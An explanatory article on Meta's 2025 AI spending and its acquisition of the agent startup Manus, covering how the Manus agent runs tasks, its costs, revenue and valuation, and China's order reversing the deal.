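# Meta's purchase of Manus and its 2025 spending on AI talent, startups and data centres

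## Why Meta went shopping for AI in 2025

In late December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese roots that makes AI agents. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put the price at more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the parties to withdraw the deal (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). On 1 September 2026 Manus announced that it was an independent company again, with its founders still in charge.

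Meta had completed its purchase of Manus before it had to undo it. The law firm O'Melveny, in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), dated the closing to December 2025 and noted that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when the order came. Some news stories make it sound as if the purchase was never completed. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026), for example, describes a "proposed acquisition" that fell through.

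Manus was the last in a run of purchases. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion (Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025) for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Over the summer it hired researchers from rival laboratories on very large pay packages, and in December it also bought Limitless, a maker of AI wearables. According to the accounts in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta spent a total of $64 million on stakes in private companies from 2021 to 2024, then $18.3 billion in 2025. Its cash spending on whole businesses rose from $270 million in 2024 to $4.2 billion in 2025. These totals are not limited to AI, but Scale AI accounts for about three quarters of the $18.3 billion.

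### An advertising company with a model problem

Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's money. In the first quarter of 2025, when 3.43 billion people a day used at least one of its apps, Meta earned $41.4 billion of its $42.3 billion in revenue from ads (Meta, 2026). Its other segment, Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $4.2 billion that quarter.

The ads earn enough to make very large bets affordable. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the second quarter gives an operating profit of $20.4 billion. At that rate the Scale AI stake cost about nine weeks of profit, and Manus about nine days. (Meta borrowed as well. Its long-term debt roughly doubled during 2025, to $58.7 billion, in a year when it was also building data centres and buying back its own shares.)

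It is less obvious how an advertising company gets its money back from a better AI model. Meta already used AI to choose which posts and ads each person sees, and improvements there raise revenue fairly directly, but a better chatbot does not do so as directly. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and can sell AI to the same customers, and OpenAI sells subscriptions. Meta had no comparable business in early 2025, and it let outsiders download its models for free. A stronger model could keep people in its apps for longer or become the basis of a new business. Bloomberg's reporters saw the Manus purchase as part of an effort to build such a business around what Meta had already spent on AI.

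Meta founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR created PyTorch, a free programming framework that OpenAI later adopted as its standard. In February 2023 Meta began releasing Llama, a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict, and so write, more text). In Meta's own tests in April 2024, the larger of the first two Llama 3 models beat Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on most benchmarks, although Sonnet was only the mid-sized of Anthropic's three Claude 3 models.

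The release of Llama 4 went worse. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, and announced that Llama 4 had outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by having people vote between pairs of answers. The score came from an unreleased "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the model people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have been clearer and that they would change their rules. Some users went further and accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta denied.

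I would not put too much weight on that episode, however.

The larger problem was that Meta never released Behemoth, the model meant to be the family's flagship. Scout and Maverick were the small members of the family. Training Scout took about a sixth of the computation that Meta had used for the largest Llama 3.1 model a year earlier, and training Maverick took even less. Behemoth had around 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), five times as many as Maverick. It was still in training in April, and Meta had built Maverick partly by training it to imitate Behemoth. Meta's leaders then began to doubt that Behemoth was capable enough, and they delayed its release.

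Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was unhappy with Llama 4 and took personal charge. By June 2025, according to press reports, he was pressing staff to work overtime, trying to recruit researchers at his homes and pursuing a deal with Scale AI.

Zuckerberg evidently thought Meta's problem was a shortage of talent. With plenty of cash and a late flagship model, the company had good reason to buy talent it could not develop quickly. But it already employed a large and distinguished research staff, and some of its difficulty may have been disagreement about direction. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had responded to ChatGPT's success by saying that large language models are best as an aid to writing. Hiring more researchers would not settle that disagreement unless someone also decided who was in charge, which may be part of why Zuckerberg looked for a new head of AI too.

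### Agents, frontier models and superintelligence

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. If someone wants to compare ten flats to rent, a simple chatbot offers advice on what to look for, while an agent opens the listings, copies the rents and floor areas into a spreadsheet, replaces two flats that are no longer available, and returns the file.

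Such a system consists of a model and an agent software layer, which provides the planning, memory, tools and computer control that turn the model's output into actions. Manus emphasised this software layer. When it announced the sale, it described its role as an "execution layer" and reported that its agent had already powered the creation of more than 80 million virtual computers, which are simulated machines that run on a provider's servers.

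A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at the time, so it loses that status as better models appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020, but by February 2023 Meta had reported that a Llama model with less than a tenth as many parameters beat it on most language benchmarks. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep spending on both people and machines.

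Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that exceeds human ability, but Meta uses the word for AI that serves an individual user. When Meta (2025) published its second-quarter results, Zuckerberg spoke of "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". This might mean an assistant that knows a person's diary, finances and health, and plans their year better than any human adviser could. The phrase is vague about how far beyond human ability the assistant has to go. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the Scale AI founder who became Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in its more alarming sense when he warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or drive it extinct.

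Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on 30 June 2025, under Wang, to bring Meta's AI model, research and product teams into one division. When Meta (2026) forecast another steep rise in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly servers and data centres), it gave supporting MSL and its core business as main reasons.

### Buying people and buying machines

A buyer who takes over a whole company gets its product, code, customers and staff together. With Manus, Meta got a running subscription service and a team of about 100, according to Fortune (2025). The $2 billion price works out to about $20 million per employee, which is high for an acqui-hire (a deal made mainly to get the staff) but more reasonable if Meta wanted the product. Governments can also review a change of ownership, even after the buyer has paid, as the NDRC did with Manus.

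A minority investment normally leaves a company's management in place, but in the Scale AI deal the founder, Wang, moved to Meta. Meta's shares carried no votes, and it told its own shareholders that it had no significant influence over Scale AI's operations, so on paper the investment was passive. Yet Wang was running MSL before the month was out, and it is hard to believe that Meta would have paid the same price for the shares without him. The arrangement is awkward for Meta because it holds a stake in a company that has just lost its leader, and owning that stake does not oblige him to stay at Meta.

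A company can hire researchers one at a time without finding a seller or, as a rule, going through a merger review. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg offered packages worth between $1 million and $100 million to people at OpenAI and Google. The employer gains the recruits' know-how, but they cannot lawfully bring their old laboratory's confidential code, and they can leave. Their pay is counted together with everyone else's. In the first quarter of 2026 Meta spent 24% more on employee compensation than a year earlier, with a headcount only 1% higher. AI researchers cannot account for all of that increase in a workforce of 78,000, but Meta said it expected compensation to keep rising because of technical talent, including a full year of pay for the 2025 hires.

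Computing capacity is a more ordinary purchase, and a much bigger one. Meta's payments for property and equipment in 2025 came to $69.7 billion, more than four times the reported prices of Scale AI and Manus combined. A company with enough money and electricity can order more servers if it is willing to wait for chips, and it knows roughly what it will get. Meta spreads the cost of most of its servers over five and a half years. It can also transfer capacity to others, and in June 2025 it earmarked about $2 billion of data-centre assets for an outside partner that would develop them jointly. Meta can't do the same with researchers, who choose their employer and may be worth a great deal or very little depending on whom they work with. Spending on computing or researchers is also of limited use without the other. Meta had the machines to train Behemoth but did not get a model it was willing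 to release.

### The deals of 2025

The table gives the main transactions in order of date. Meta bought some smaller startups during the year as well.

| Date | Deal | Form | Price | Who gave the price | What Meta bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Scale AI | Non-voting minority stake (49%) | $14.3 billion | Press for the total; Meta disclosed $13.79 billion of it | Shares in a data company, and its founder as head of AI |
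| From June 2025 | Researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere | Individual hires | Offers of $1 million to $100 million each | Press | Experience in building frontier models |
| December 2025 | Limitless | Whole company | Not public | Nobody | A maker of AI wearables |
| December 2025 | Manus | Whole company | More than $2 billion | Press | An AI agent, its subscription business and about 100 staff |

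Only the $13.79 billion figure comes from Meta's accounts. It is the part of the Scale AI payment that Meta booked as an investment. Meta recorded the rest of the reported total, about half a billion dollars, some other way.

Meta declined to disclose what it paid for Manus. Bloomberg reported "more than $2 billion", citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, and TechNode later gave about $2 billion. A little over $2 billion is a safer figure than the range of $2 to 3 billion that also circulates, because the upper end of that range has little support. The range appears in an investor news feed, *Chinese Regulators Review Meta's $2B Manus Acquisition After Singapore Relocation*, which also links the purchase to some $121 billion of binding commitments for staff moves and intellectual property. That cannot be right for a company of 100 people, and Meta attributes commitments of this kind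 mostly to cloud capacity, servers and data centres.

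## What Meta bought when it bought Manus

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company that makes Manus, in China in 2022. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that let people use several other companies' chatbots through one interface. By 2024 Monica had more than ten million users and was profitable, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 and moved to Singapore that summer. It never trained its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model, like GPT or Llama, on which others can build products) and paid to use models from Meta's competitors instead. That makes it a slightly odd purchase for Meta, which lacked a strong model.

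### How the agent does a job

Suppose a recruiter uploads 20 résumés to Manus and asks it to check each candidate's current employer online and return a ranked shortlist in a spreadsheet.

Manus starts by creating a virtual computer for the job. As Manus explained in January 2026, every task gets its own machine in the cloud, with a browser, a file system, an internet connection and ordinary software. Nothing that happens on one machine affects another, so the agent can safely do almost anything there, even wipe the disk. According to Amazon Web Services' *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025), each machine starts in about 125 milliseconds and takes up 5 mebibytes of memory. (The memory figure is presumably just the overhead of the virtualisation, since no modern browser would fit in that.)

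A planner agent then splits the request into subtasks, and executor agents carry them out, as Tizkova describes in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*. Tizkova works at E2B, which supplies the platform for the virtual computers. For the recruiter, the plan might be to read the résumés, look up the employers, score the candidates and build the spreadsheet.

The executor works in a loop, which Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, describes in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025). The software sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to go on: the instructions, the list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with one action, such as opening the first résumé. The software performs that action on the virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats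 until the job is done, which takes about 50 actions for a typical task.

By October 2025, Manus gave the model only 10 to 20 basic tools, for things like reading and writing files, running commands, searching and operating the browser, as Ji explained in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. Models given a long list of tools tend to pick the wrong one or call one that doesn't exist. So Manus installs everything else as programs on the virtual computer, and the model finds and runs them much as a person would. The model can also write its own programs. To compare the candidates' years of experience, for example, it could write a short script that does the arithmetic and returns only the ranking, so the model doesn't have to read the raw numbers.

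After 20 résumés and a few dozen web pages, the record gets very long. Some models accept a million tokens (fragments of words), but Ji found that most of them start to repeat themselves and lose quality at around 128,000 to 200,000. Manus therefore uses files as memory. It removes the text of old résumés and web pages from the record but keeps the résumés' file locations and the pages' addresses. If the seventeenth candidate once worked with the third, the agent can open the third résumé again. Manus summarises the record only when removing text no longer frees enough space, because a summary permanently loses information, though it can save the full record to a file first.

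An agent can also drift from its task. Early versions of Manus kept a to-do list in a file and rewrote it after each step, which put the goal back at the end of the record, where the model was more likely to use it. This was wasteful, because in spring 2025 updating the list took up roughly a third of the agent's actions in some tasks. By October, Manus had given the job to the separate planner agent.

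Ji's example of a task that goes wrong is reviewing a batch of 20 résumés. The record fills up with near-identical steps, and the model starts to copy the pattern instead of assessing each candidate. It then overgeneralises or makes things up. To prevent this, Manus added small random variations to the record's wording and layout. It also leaves mistakes in the record, which makes the model less likely to repeat them. If a company's website fails to load, for example, the failed attempt stays in.

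Manus later added another way to handle such batches, called Wide Research. The main agent divides the résumés among several subagents and specifies which fields each must return, so the answers fit together as rows in one spreadsheet. Each subagent starts with a fresh record, so the twentieth candidate should be assessed as thoroughly as the first.

The recruiter can close the laptop while the agent works. Before doing anything sensitive, such as acting on a website where the recruiter is logged in, the agent has to ask for confirmation or hand over the controls. When the work stops, the virtual computer goes to sleep, and Manus may delete it after 7 days for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers. A user who returns after that gets the finished files and uploads back on a new virtual computer, but not the agent's temporary working files.

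### Rented models

The first version of Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, according to *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech*. By October 2025 Manus had stopped using open models, which anyone can download and run, and was renting models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Ji favoured Claude for coding, Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics and reasoning.

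At an earlier startup, Ji had trained language models from scratch. Each round of training and testing took a week or two, and then GPT-3 made his models irrelevant. At Manus he wanted to make improvements in hours. He also wanted the product to get better whenever somebody else's model did, so the team regularly tested its software with weaker and stronger models to check that a stronger one helped.

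Renting expensive models could be cheaper than running free ones because of how providers cache repeated input. The software sends the entire record to the model at every step, so Manus's agent reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes. Most of that text is unchanged from the previous step, and a provider can store the computation for the unchanged part in a cache. In July 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens for new input to Claude Sonnet and 30 cents for cached input. Ji called the share of input that comes from the cache the single most important measure for an agent in commercial use. Putting a clock time at the top of the instructions lowers that share, because the time changes every second and everything after it is charged at full price again. Manus found that the big providers ran these caches better than it could with open software.

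A rough calculation shows how much Manus's costs depended on this. By December 2025 the agent had processed 147 trillion tokens. At Claude Sonnet's list prices, that much input would cost about $44 million if all of it came from the cache, and about $440 million if none did. Manus's total revenue up to then can't have been much more than $95 million, even if it had earned at its December rate from the first day. The real bill is unknown, since Manus used other models too and may have had discounts. But a badly designed record could have cost Manus more than it earned, and knowing how to avoid that was part of what Meta paid for.

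However, Ji had published most of this knowledge in July 2025, five months before the sale. Manus had also rebuilt its software about five times by October, and Ji said the biggest improvements had come from removing parts and relying more on the model. If that continues, each new model will reduce the need for the software layer Manus specialised in.

### How good was it?

When Manus launched in March 2025, it advertised state-of-the-art results on GAIA, a public benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. These results greatly helped its early reputation. But Ji later called GAIA "super misaligned" with users, who disliked some of the models that scored well on it. Manus switched to relying mainly on users' star ratings after each task, along with its own automated tests and human reviewers to judge things like whether a website looked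 good.

In the autumn, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* introduced a harder test, made up of 240 real projects from freelancers on the site Upwork, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus ranked first at the benchmark's launch, with 2.5% of its projects judged acceptable.

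That works out to about six projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a standard setup without Manus's software, scored 2.08%, or about five. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent completed three. Manus was the leading agent on this test, but it beat one of the models it could rent by only one project, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Manus 1.6 Max, from December 2025, completed one more project than the earlier version.

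The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, more than five times Manus's best score, though most of its work was still not good enough for a client. The test setup had changed as well as the model. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $30 in the original tests, and it ran in Anthropic's own coding agent with a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the work. Agent software evidently still matters, but here a small research team had added the second agent to an off-the-shelf product.

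### Staff, subscribers and revenue

Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco when it published its figures on 17 December 2025, and was about to open an office in Paris. Subscriptions were bringing in more than $100 million a year. Usage charges and other income took the total run rate above $125 million.

A run rate is the current pace of revenue scaled up to a full year, so this figure was not what Manus earned in 2025. It also does not measure profit.

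Manus's growth was less steady than it looked. Its run rate had already reached $90 million by August, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025). In December it said it had grown by more than 20% a month since it released version 1.5 in mid-October. Two months of growth at 20% would put the October figure at about $87 million, slightly less than in August. Anna Fang of ZhenFund, an early investor, also dated the growth of 20% to 30% a month to the October release, in Caixin Global's *Meta acquires Chinese-founded AI agent startup Manus* (2025). Revenue seems to have stood still for a couple of months and then grown quickly again with the new version, which reportedly cut the time for some tasks from 15 minutes to 4. The renewed growth made it a very good time for Manus's owners to sell to Meta.

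Manus cannot have had the millions of paying users that some accounts of the deal credit it with. Plans ran from $20 to $200 a month, according to Constellation Research's *Meta hopes to accelerate its AI agent plans with Manus acquisition* (2025). Even if everybody had the cheapest plan, $100 million a year would come from about 420,000 subscribers. Discounts could raise that number somewhat, but not into the millions. Meta spoke of "millions of users and businesses", which can include everyone on the free tier.

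### What Meta paid

A day after Bloomberg reported a figure of more than $2 billion, the Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.5 billion, plus a $500 million retention pool for employees who stayed, according to The Decoder. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report. The two amounts add up to the frequently quoted $3 billion, which explains that figure and gives it a better basis than the investor news feed did. All of these amounts are less than the total cash Meta spent on whole businesses that year.

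The $2.5 billion price was for Manus's owners, including investors who would have no further role in the company. The $500 million retention pool is best counted separately because it was pay for future work, and an employee who left early would presumably forfeit some of it. Split evenly, the pool comes to nearly $4.8 million for each of the 105 employees, although such pools are rarely split evenly.

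| | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion, with retention pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of total run rate ($125 million) | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Multiple of subscription revenue ($100 million a year) | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Multiple of April 2025 valuation ($500 million) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Price per employee | $19 million | $24 million | $29 million |

The April valuation comes from a $75 million funding round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Manus had only just started to charge customers then, so those investors were betting on a popular demonstration. By December there was a real business, and a fivefold increase in eight months is easier to understand. (A year before the Benchmark round the company had looked smaller still. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly offered about $30 million for all of it, and Xiao turned the offer down.)

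Whether 20 times revenue was too much depends almost entirely on growth. If Manus had kept growing at 20% a month for another year, its run rate would have reached $1.1 billion, and Meta would have paid little more than twice that. At the average pace from August to December, about 9% a month, the run rate would have reached about $335 million, and the price would have been about 7.5 times that. Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts 2026 revenue at $450 million in its profile *Manus*, which would make the price high but not absurd.

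### Ten days in December

Manus was trying to raise money from investors at a valuation of about $2 billion, and was not looking for a buyer, when Meta approached it in mid-December. Bloomberg reported that the two sides reached an agreement in about ten days. Zuckerberg pushed to finish before the new year, and the companies announced the sale on 29 December.

Meta paid $2.5 billion for Manus, about a quarter more than the valuation Manus was seeking from investors. This was a modest premium for full control of a fast-growing company. Manus also had reasons besides the price to accept. According to the Wall Street Journal, its leaders thought that expanding worldwide without a partner like Meta would be very hard, both practically and financially. Its agent was built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which were also building agents.

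Xiao presented the sale as a chance to grow. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup* (Smith, 2025) quotes his social media post about building agents "at a scale we could never have envisioned". In Manus's announcement, he promised that the company would join Meta "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". Manus would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website, and it hoped to eventually offer them to the businesses and people on Meta's platforms.

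Xiao became a vice president at Meta, reporting to Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer, rather than to Alexandr Wang. Manus did not become part of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### Why did Meta want it?

Meta said publicly that it would keep running and expanding the Manus service, and that it would also use Manus to provide general-purpose agents across its consumer and business products, including its chatbot, Meta AI. A separate subscription business needs its engineers to keep improving it, but *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* predicted that most of Manus's engineers and executives would instead work on combining its technology with Meta's services. Constellation Research described three possible futures for Manus: an independent brand within Meta, like Instagram; a set of features that Meta absorbs while the original business fades; or some of both. Meta's announced plan matched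 the third of these.

The revenue can't have been the main attraction, because Manus's $125 million a year is about what Meta took in every six and a half hours at the start of 2025. It mattered as evidence that people would pay for an agent. The Decoder suggested that a working subscription business might bring returns sooner than Meta's other AI spending, which might have pleased impatient investors.

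The case that Meta wanted the team is stronger. Meta had spent the summer hiring AI researchers, and half a billion dollars is a lot to spend on keeping 105 people. *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* describes the purchase partly as a continuation of that hiring. Xiao's reporting line is evidence against this, because it would have made sense to put the team under Wang if Meta had wanted them to help with its models. The Decoder took the arrangement as a sign that Meta regarded Manus as a product and not a research project. The retention pool doesn't contradict that, since the team had rebuilt its software five times in about seven months and the product would soon be outdated without them.

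Appfigures' *Meta's Mega Acquisition of Manus AI Isn't Just About The Tech* argued that the most valuable thing Meta bought was data on how people use an agent. The argument has some merit, because records of real tasks and user corrections are hard to get any other way. Ji had talked about learning from corrections that many users make, such as asking for a font that displays Chinese properly. But Appfigures, which sells data on apps, based its argument on "millions of paying users", several times more than Manus could have had. Manus also promised not to read or share users' data without their permission, which would limit what Meta could do with it.

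Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, saw the deal as a hedge for Meta's advertising business. If agents do more of people's work, fewer people may look at pages with ads. Mueller imagined a free version of Manus that would show an ad when the user checks the agent's work. Nothing Meta said or did with Manus suggests that it was trying this.

The remaining explanation, speed, fits the facts best when combined with the product. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had all launched agents for consumers, and Meta had little to show. Zuckerberg had said in October that Meta was already building an agent to help advertisers plan their campaigns. Meta was also able to build a consumer agent itself. It released one, Muse, in September 2026, which also runs on a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).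 Buying Manus gave Meta a finished agent about eight months earlier, which would also explain Zuckerberg's hurry to sign.

### What Meta did with it

Little changed for Manus's customers in the first few weeks. The company kept releasing features at its usual rate, including tools for taking meeting minutes and testing mobile apps.

Manus launched Manus Agents, its first big release under Meta's ownership, on 16 February 2026. It let people use the full Manus agent from inside a messaging app. A user scanned a QR code to link an account, and could then send text, voice messages, photos or documents and get finished work back in the same chat. For example, someone could ask by voice for a weekly summary of upcoming meetings, and the agent would read their email and send the summary on schedule. Users on every plan, including the free one, could choose between a slower model setting for difficult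 work and a faster one for simple jobs. Manus said the agent could see only the messages people sent to it, and none of their other chats.

Manus launched its agents first on Telegram, a strange choice because Telegram competes with Meta's own WhatsApp, as The Decoder noted in its headline, *Manus new "Agents" mode arrives on Telegram first despite Meta owning WhatsApp*. Manus planned to add WhatsApp, LINE and Slack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manus launches personal AI agents in Telegram* (2026). A new Slack version followed in April, but Manus's list of product announcements contains no WhatsApp launch. The choice of Telegram does at least support Xiao's claim that Manus would keep making its own decisions.

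Meta moved faster with advertisers. In the same week it added Manus to the Tools menu of Ads Manager, the software that businesses use to buy and track ads on Facebook and Instagram. All advertisers could use it, and some saw pop-up messages encouraging them to try it, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta adds Manus AI tools into Ads Manager*. The suggested uses were writing reports and researching audiences. By 21 February the main navigation panel had a shortcut to it too.

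But the shortcut was only a link to Manus's website, with a code to track where visitors came from, according to PPC Land's *Manus AI lands inside Meta Ads Manager changing how advertisers work*. In Jon Loomer Digital's *Manus AI Ads Manager Integration (Plus 7 Updates)*, an advertising specialist who followed the link picked an example prompt for generating Instagram ads, had to log in, and reached a paid product with a seven-day trial. He called it "little more than an ad promoting a Meta-owned product", but allowed that other advertisers might have had access to something better. The link was a cheap way for Meta to put Manus in front of millions of businesses, but it did not yet give them an agent that could run their campaigns.

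A more useful connection came on 18 March, when Manus released connectors for Ads Manager, Instagram and Instagram's marketplace for creators. A connector links a user's account on another service to the agent, so a business could now ask Manus about its own campaigns without copying the figures over by hand. But Manus already offered connectors for Google Drive and Slack, and it had not needed to share an owner with those services to build them.

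Two days earlier Manus had released a desktop version, which let the agent work with files and programs on the user's own machine. Manus acknowledged in *Introducing My Computer* that people keep their most important work there rather than on a virtual computer in the cloud. The desktop version was also a product for Manus's own subscribers.

When China ordered the deal reversed on 27 April, Manus had not announced a version of its agent inside Meta AI, the only product Meta had named when it bought the company. The two businesses were more closely integrated internally. When they separated in June, Meta had to cut off Manus employees' access to its internal systems and stop its own staff from using Manus at work, according to Sacra.

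## How China had the Manus purchase reversed

Manus spent the second half of 2025 cutting its ties with China, in large part because of American rules on investing in Chinese AI. By December, an American company could buy Manus with little trouble from the US government. But the Chinese government objected to the sale partly because Manus had left China.

### Leaving China

Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and most of its researchers and engineers worked in China while they built Manus. They built it for customers outside China, mainly in North America, Japan and South Korea, because it ran on American models that were unavailable in China. The company's early investors were Chinese. ZhenFund, a venture capital firm, led a round in 2023, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China, joined in November 2024. Early in 2025 several Chinese local governments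 also offered money, but the founders turned them down because they feared that ties to the government would invite scrutiny in the West.

The scrutiny came anyway, over the $75 million round that Benchmark led in April 2025. Since January, American investors had been required to notify the US Treasury of many investments in Chinese AI companies, and some were illegal. In May the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not apply, because Manus did not train its own foundation models and because Butterfly Effect was a Cayman Islands company. The Cayman Islands argument depends on where a company is registered, not on where its people work, and Meta would later need much the same argument in Beijing.

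That summer the company moved to Singapore, along with its three founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, the head of product. Of its roughly 120 employees in China, it moved around 40 core technical staff and laid off the rest. It also closed its Chinese social media accounts, blocked access from mainland China and shelved a Chinese version of Manus that it had announced with Alibaba's Qwen team. After that, people in Washington largely stopped worrying about the Treasury's review.

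A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., took over the agent outside China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* gives the company's registration number, which begins with 2023, the year of registration in Singapore's numbering system. So the group already had a company there two years before it moved its engineers.

The original Chinese company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, probably survived, though with little left in it. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *The Manus Decision* (2026) that Butterfly Effect had dissolved it. But the Wall Street Journal reported that the Beijing company still existed, and TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) names it as the team behind Manus. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, a Chinese legal article, also describes domestic companies that kept some minor business after the important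 parts had left.

Meta took the separation further when it bought Manus. It promised that no Chinese ownership interests would remain, Fortune reported at the time, so Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund had to sell their shares.

### From review to order

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026, ten days after the sale, that it would assess the deal. According to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), the ministry said companies must follow Chinese law when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data across borders or take part in mergers. It said it would work with other agencies to check whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment.

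It is strange to check outbound investment when an American company buys a Singaporean one, but the check makes more sense if the ministry was also looking at Manus's move to Singapore. In that move, a Chinese company set up its main business abroad and sent its engineers and technology there.

The Washington Post reported on March 25 that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country. Manus had its headquarters in Singapore by then, so the executives must have been in China when the ban took effect. The ban gave officials leverage over them that an order sent to Singapore would not have.

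On 27 April the NDRC announced that it had prohibited "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny pointed out that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The NDRC therefore didn't have to specify which company it had authority over, which was the weakest point in its case.

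Some observers connected the order with diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* noted that it came a few days before a possible visit to China by Donald Trump, while the two governments were negotiating over investment. O'Melveny also thought the timing was hardly accidental. The visit may well have influenced which week the NDRC chose, but it is a poor explanation for the decision itself. Officials had been working on the case since January. The review ended within 80 working days of the commerce ministry's announcement, and Chinese security reviews can take up to about 150. The unwinding also went ahead after the visit was no longer news.

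### Which law did China use?

The commerce ministry had talked mostly about exports and technology transfer in January. The NDRC instead appears to have used the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. O'Melveny inferred this because the decision came from the office that runs those reviews.

China's export rules were poorly suited to reversing the purchase. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Morgan Lewis found no entry in it for large language models, generative AI or AI agents, even after an update in July 2025. The closest entry, added in 2020 with recommendation algorithms in mind, covers technology for pushing personalised information to users, which is different from software that plans a task and operates a browser. Even if Manus had broken the export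 rules, the rules would not have allowed the government to cancel a change of ownership.

According to press reports, officials also considered using competition law. They would have needed evidence that the purchase harmed competition and would have had to publish their reasoning. That would have been awkward because Manus was a small company with many larger rivals and had blocked its own service in China.

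| Law | What officials would have had to show | Could it reverse the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Export control and technology transfer | Manus exported a restricted technology without permission | No |
| Cross-border data rules | Manus sent data out of China unlawfully | No |
| Competition law | The sale harmed competition | Yes, after a long review |
| Foreign investment security review | The sale might affect national security | Yes |

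The security review measures were much easier to use. They apply to "important information technology" and other broad sectors without listing specific products, and they let the government reverse a deal even after it has closed.

But the rules cover investment in China. Crowell & Moring's *China Issues Rules Governing National Security Reviews of Foreign Investment* (2020) translates the definition as investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly within China". Meta, a Delaware company, bought a business run from Singapore. When the order came out, Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* listed jurisdiction first among its open questions.

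A fairly ordinary answer rests on the word "indirectly". A foreigner who buys a Cayman Islands holding company also gets whatever that company owns in China. If Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was still part of the group in December, Meta bought it too, and so invested indirectly in China. But if China relied on this argument, Meta could have offered to give up the Beijing company, which had little left in it, and keep the rest.

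The article from CTILS goes further and treats the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single transfer. First the group sent its key staff and technology abroad, leaving only minor business in its Chinese companies. Then Meta bought the part that had moved. The steps were separate transactions on paper, but together they transferred the core of a Chinese business to a foreign owner. Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law requires a security review of any foreign investment that may affect national security, and on this view the two steps together count as such an investment.

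Morgan Lewis thinks the NDRC reasoned in much the same way, looking at where Manus's engineers had developed the technology, where they had gained their expertise and how the intellectual property had left the Chinese company. The choice of the word "project" supports this reading.

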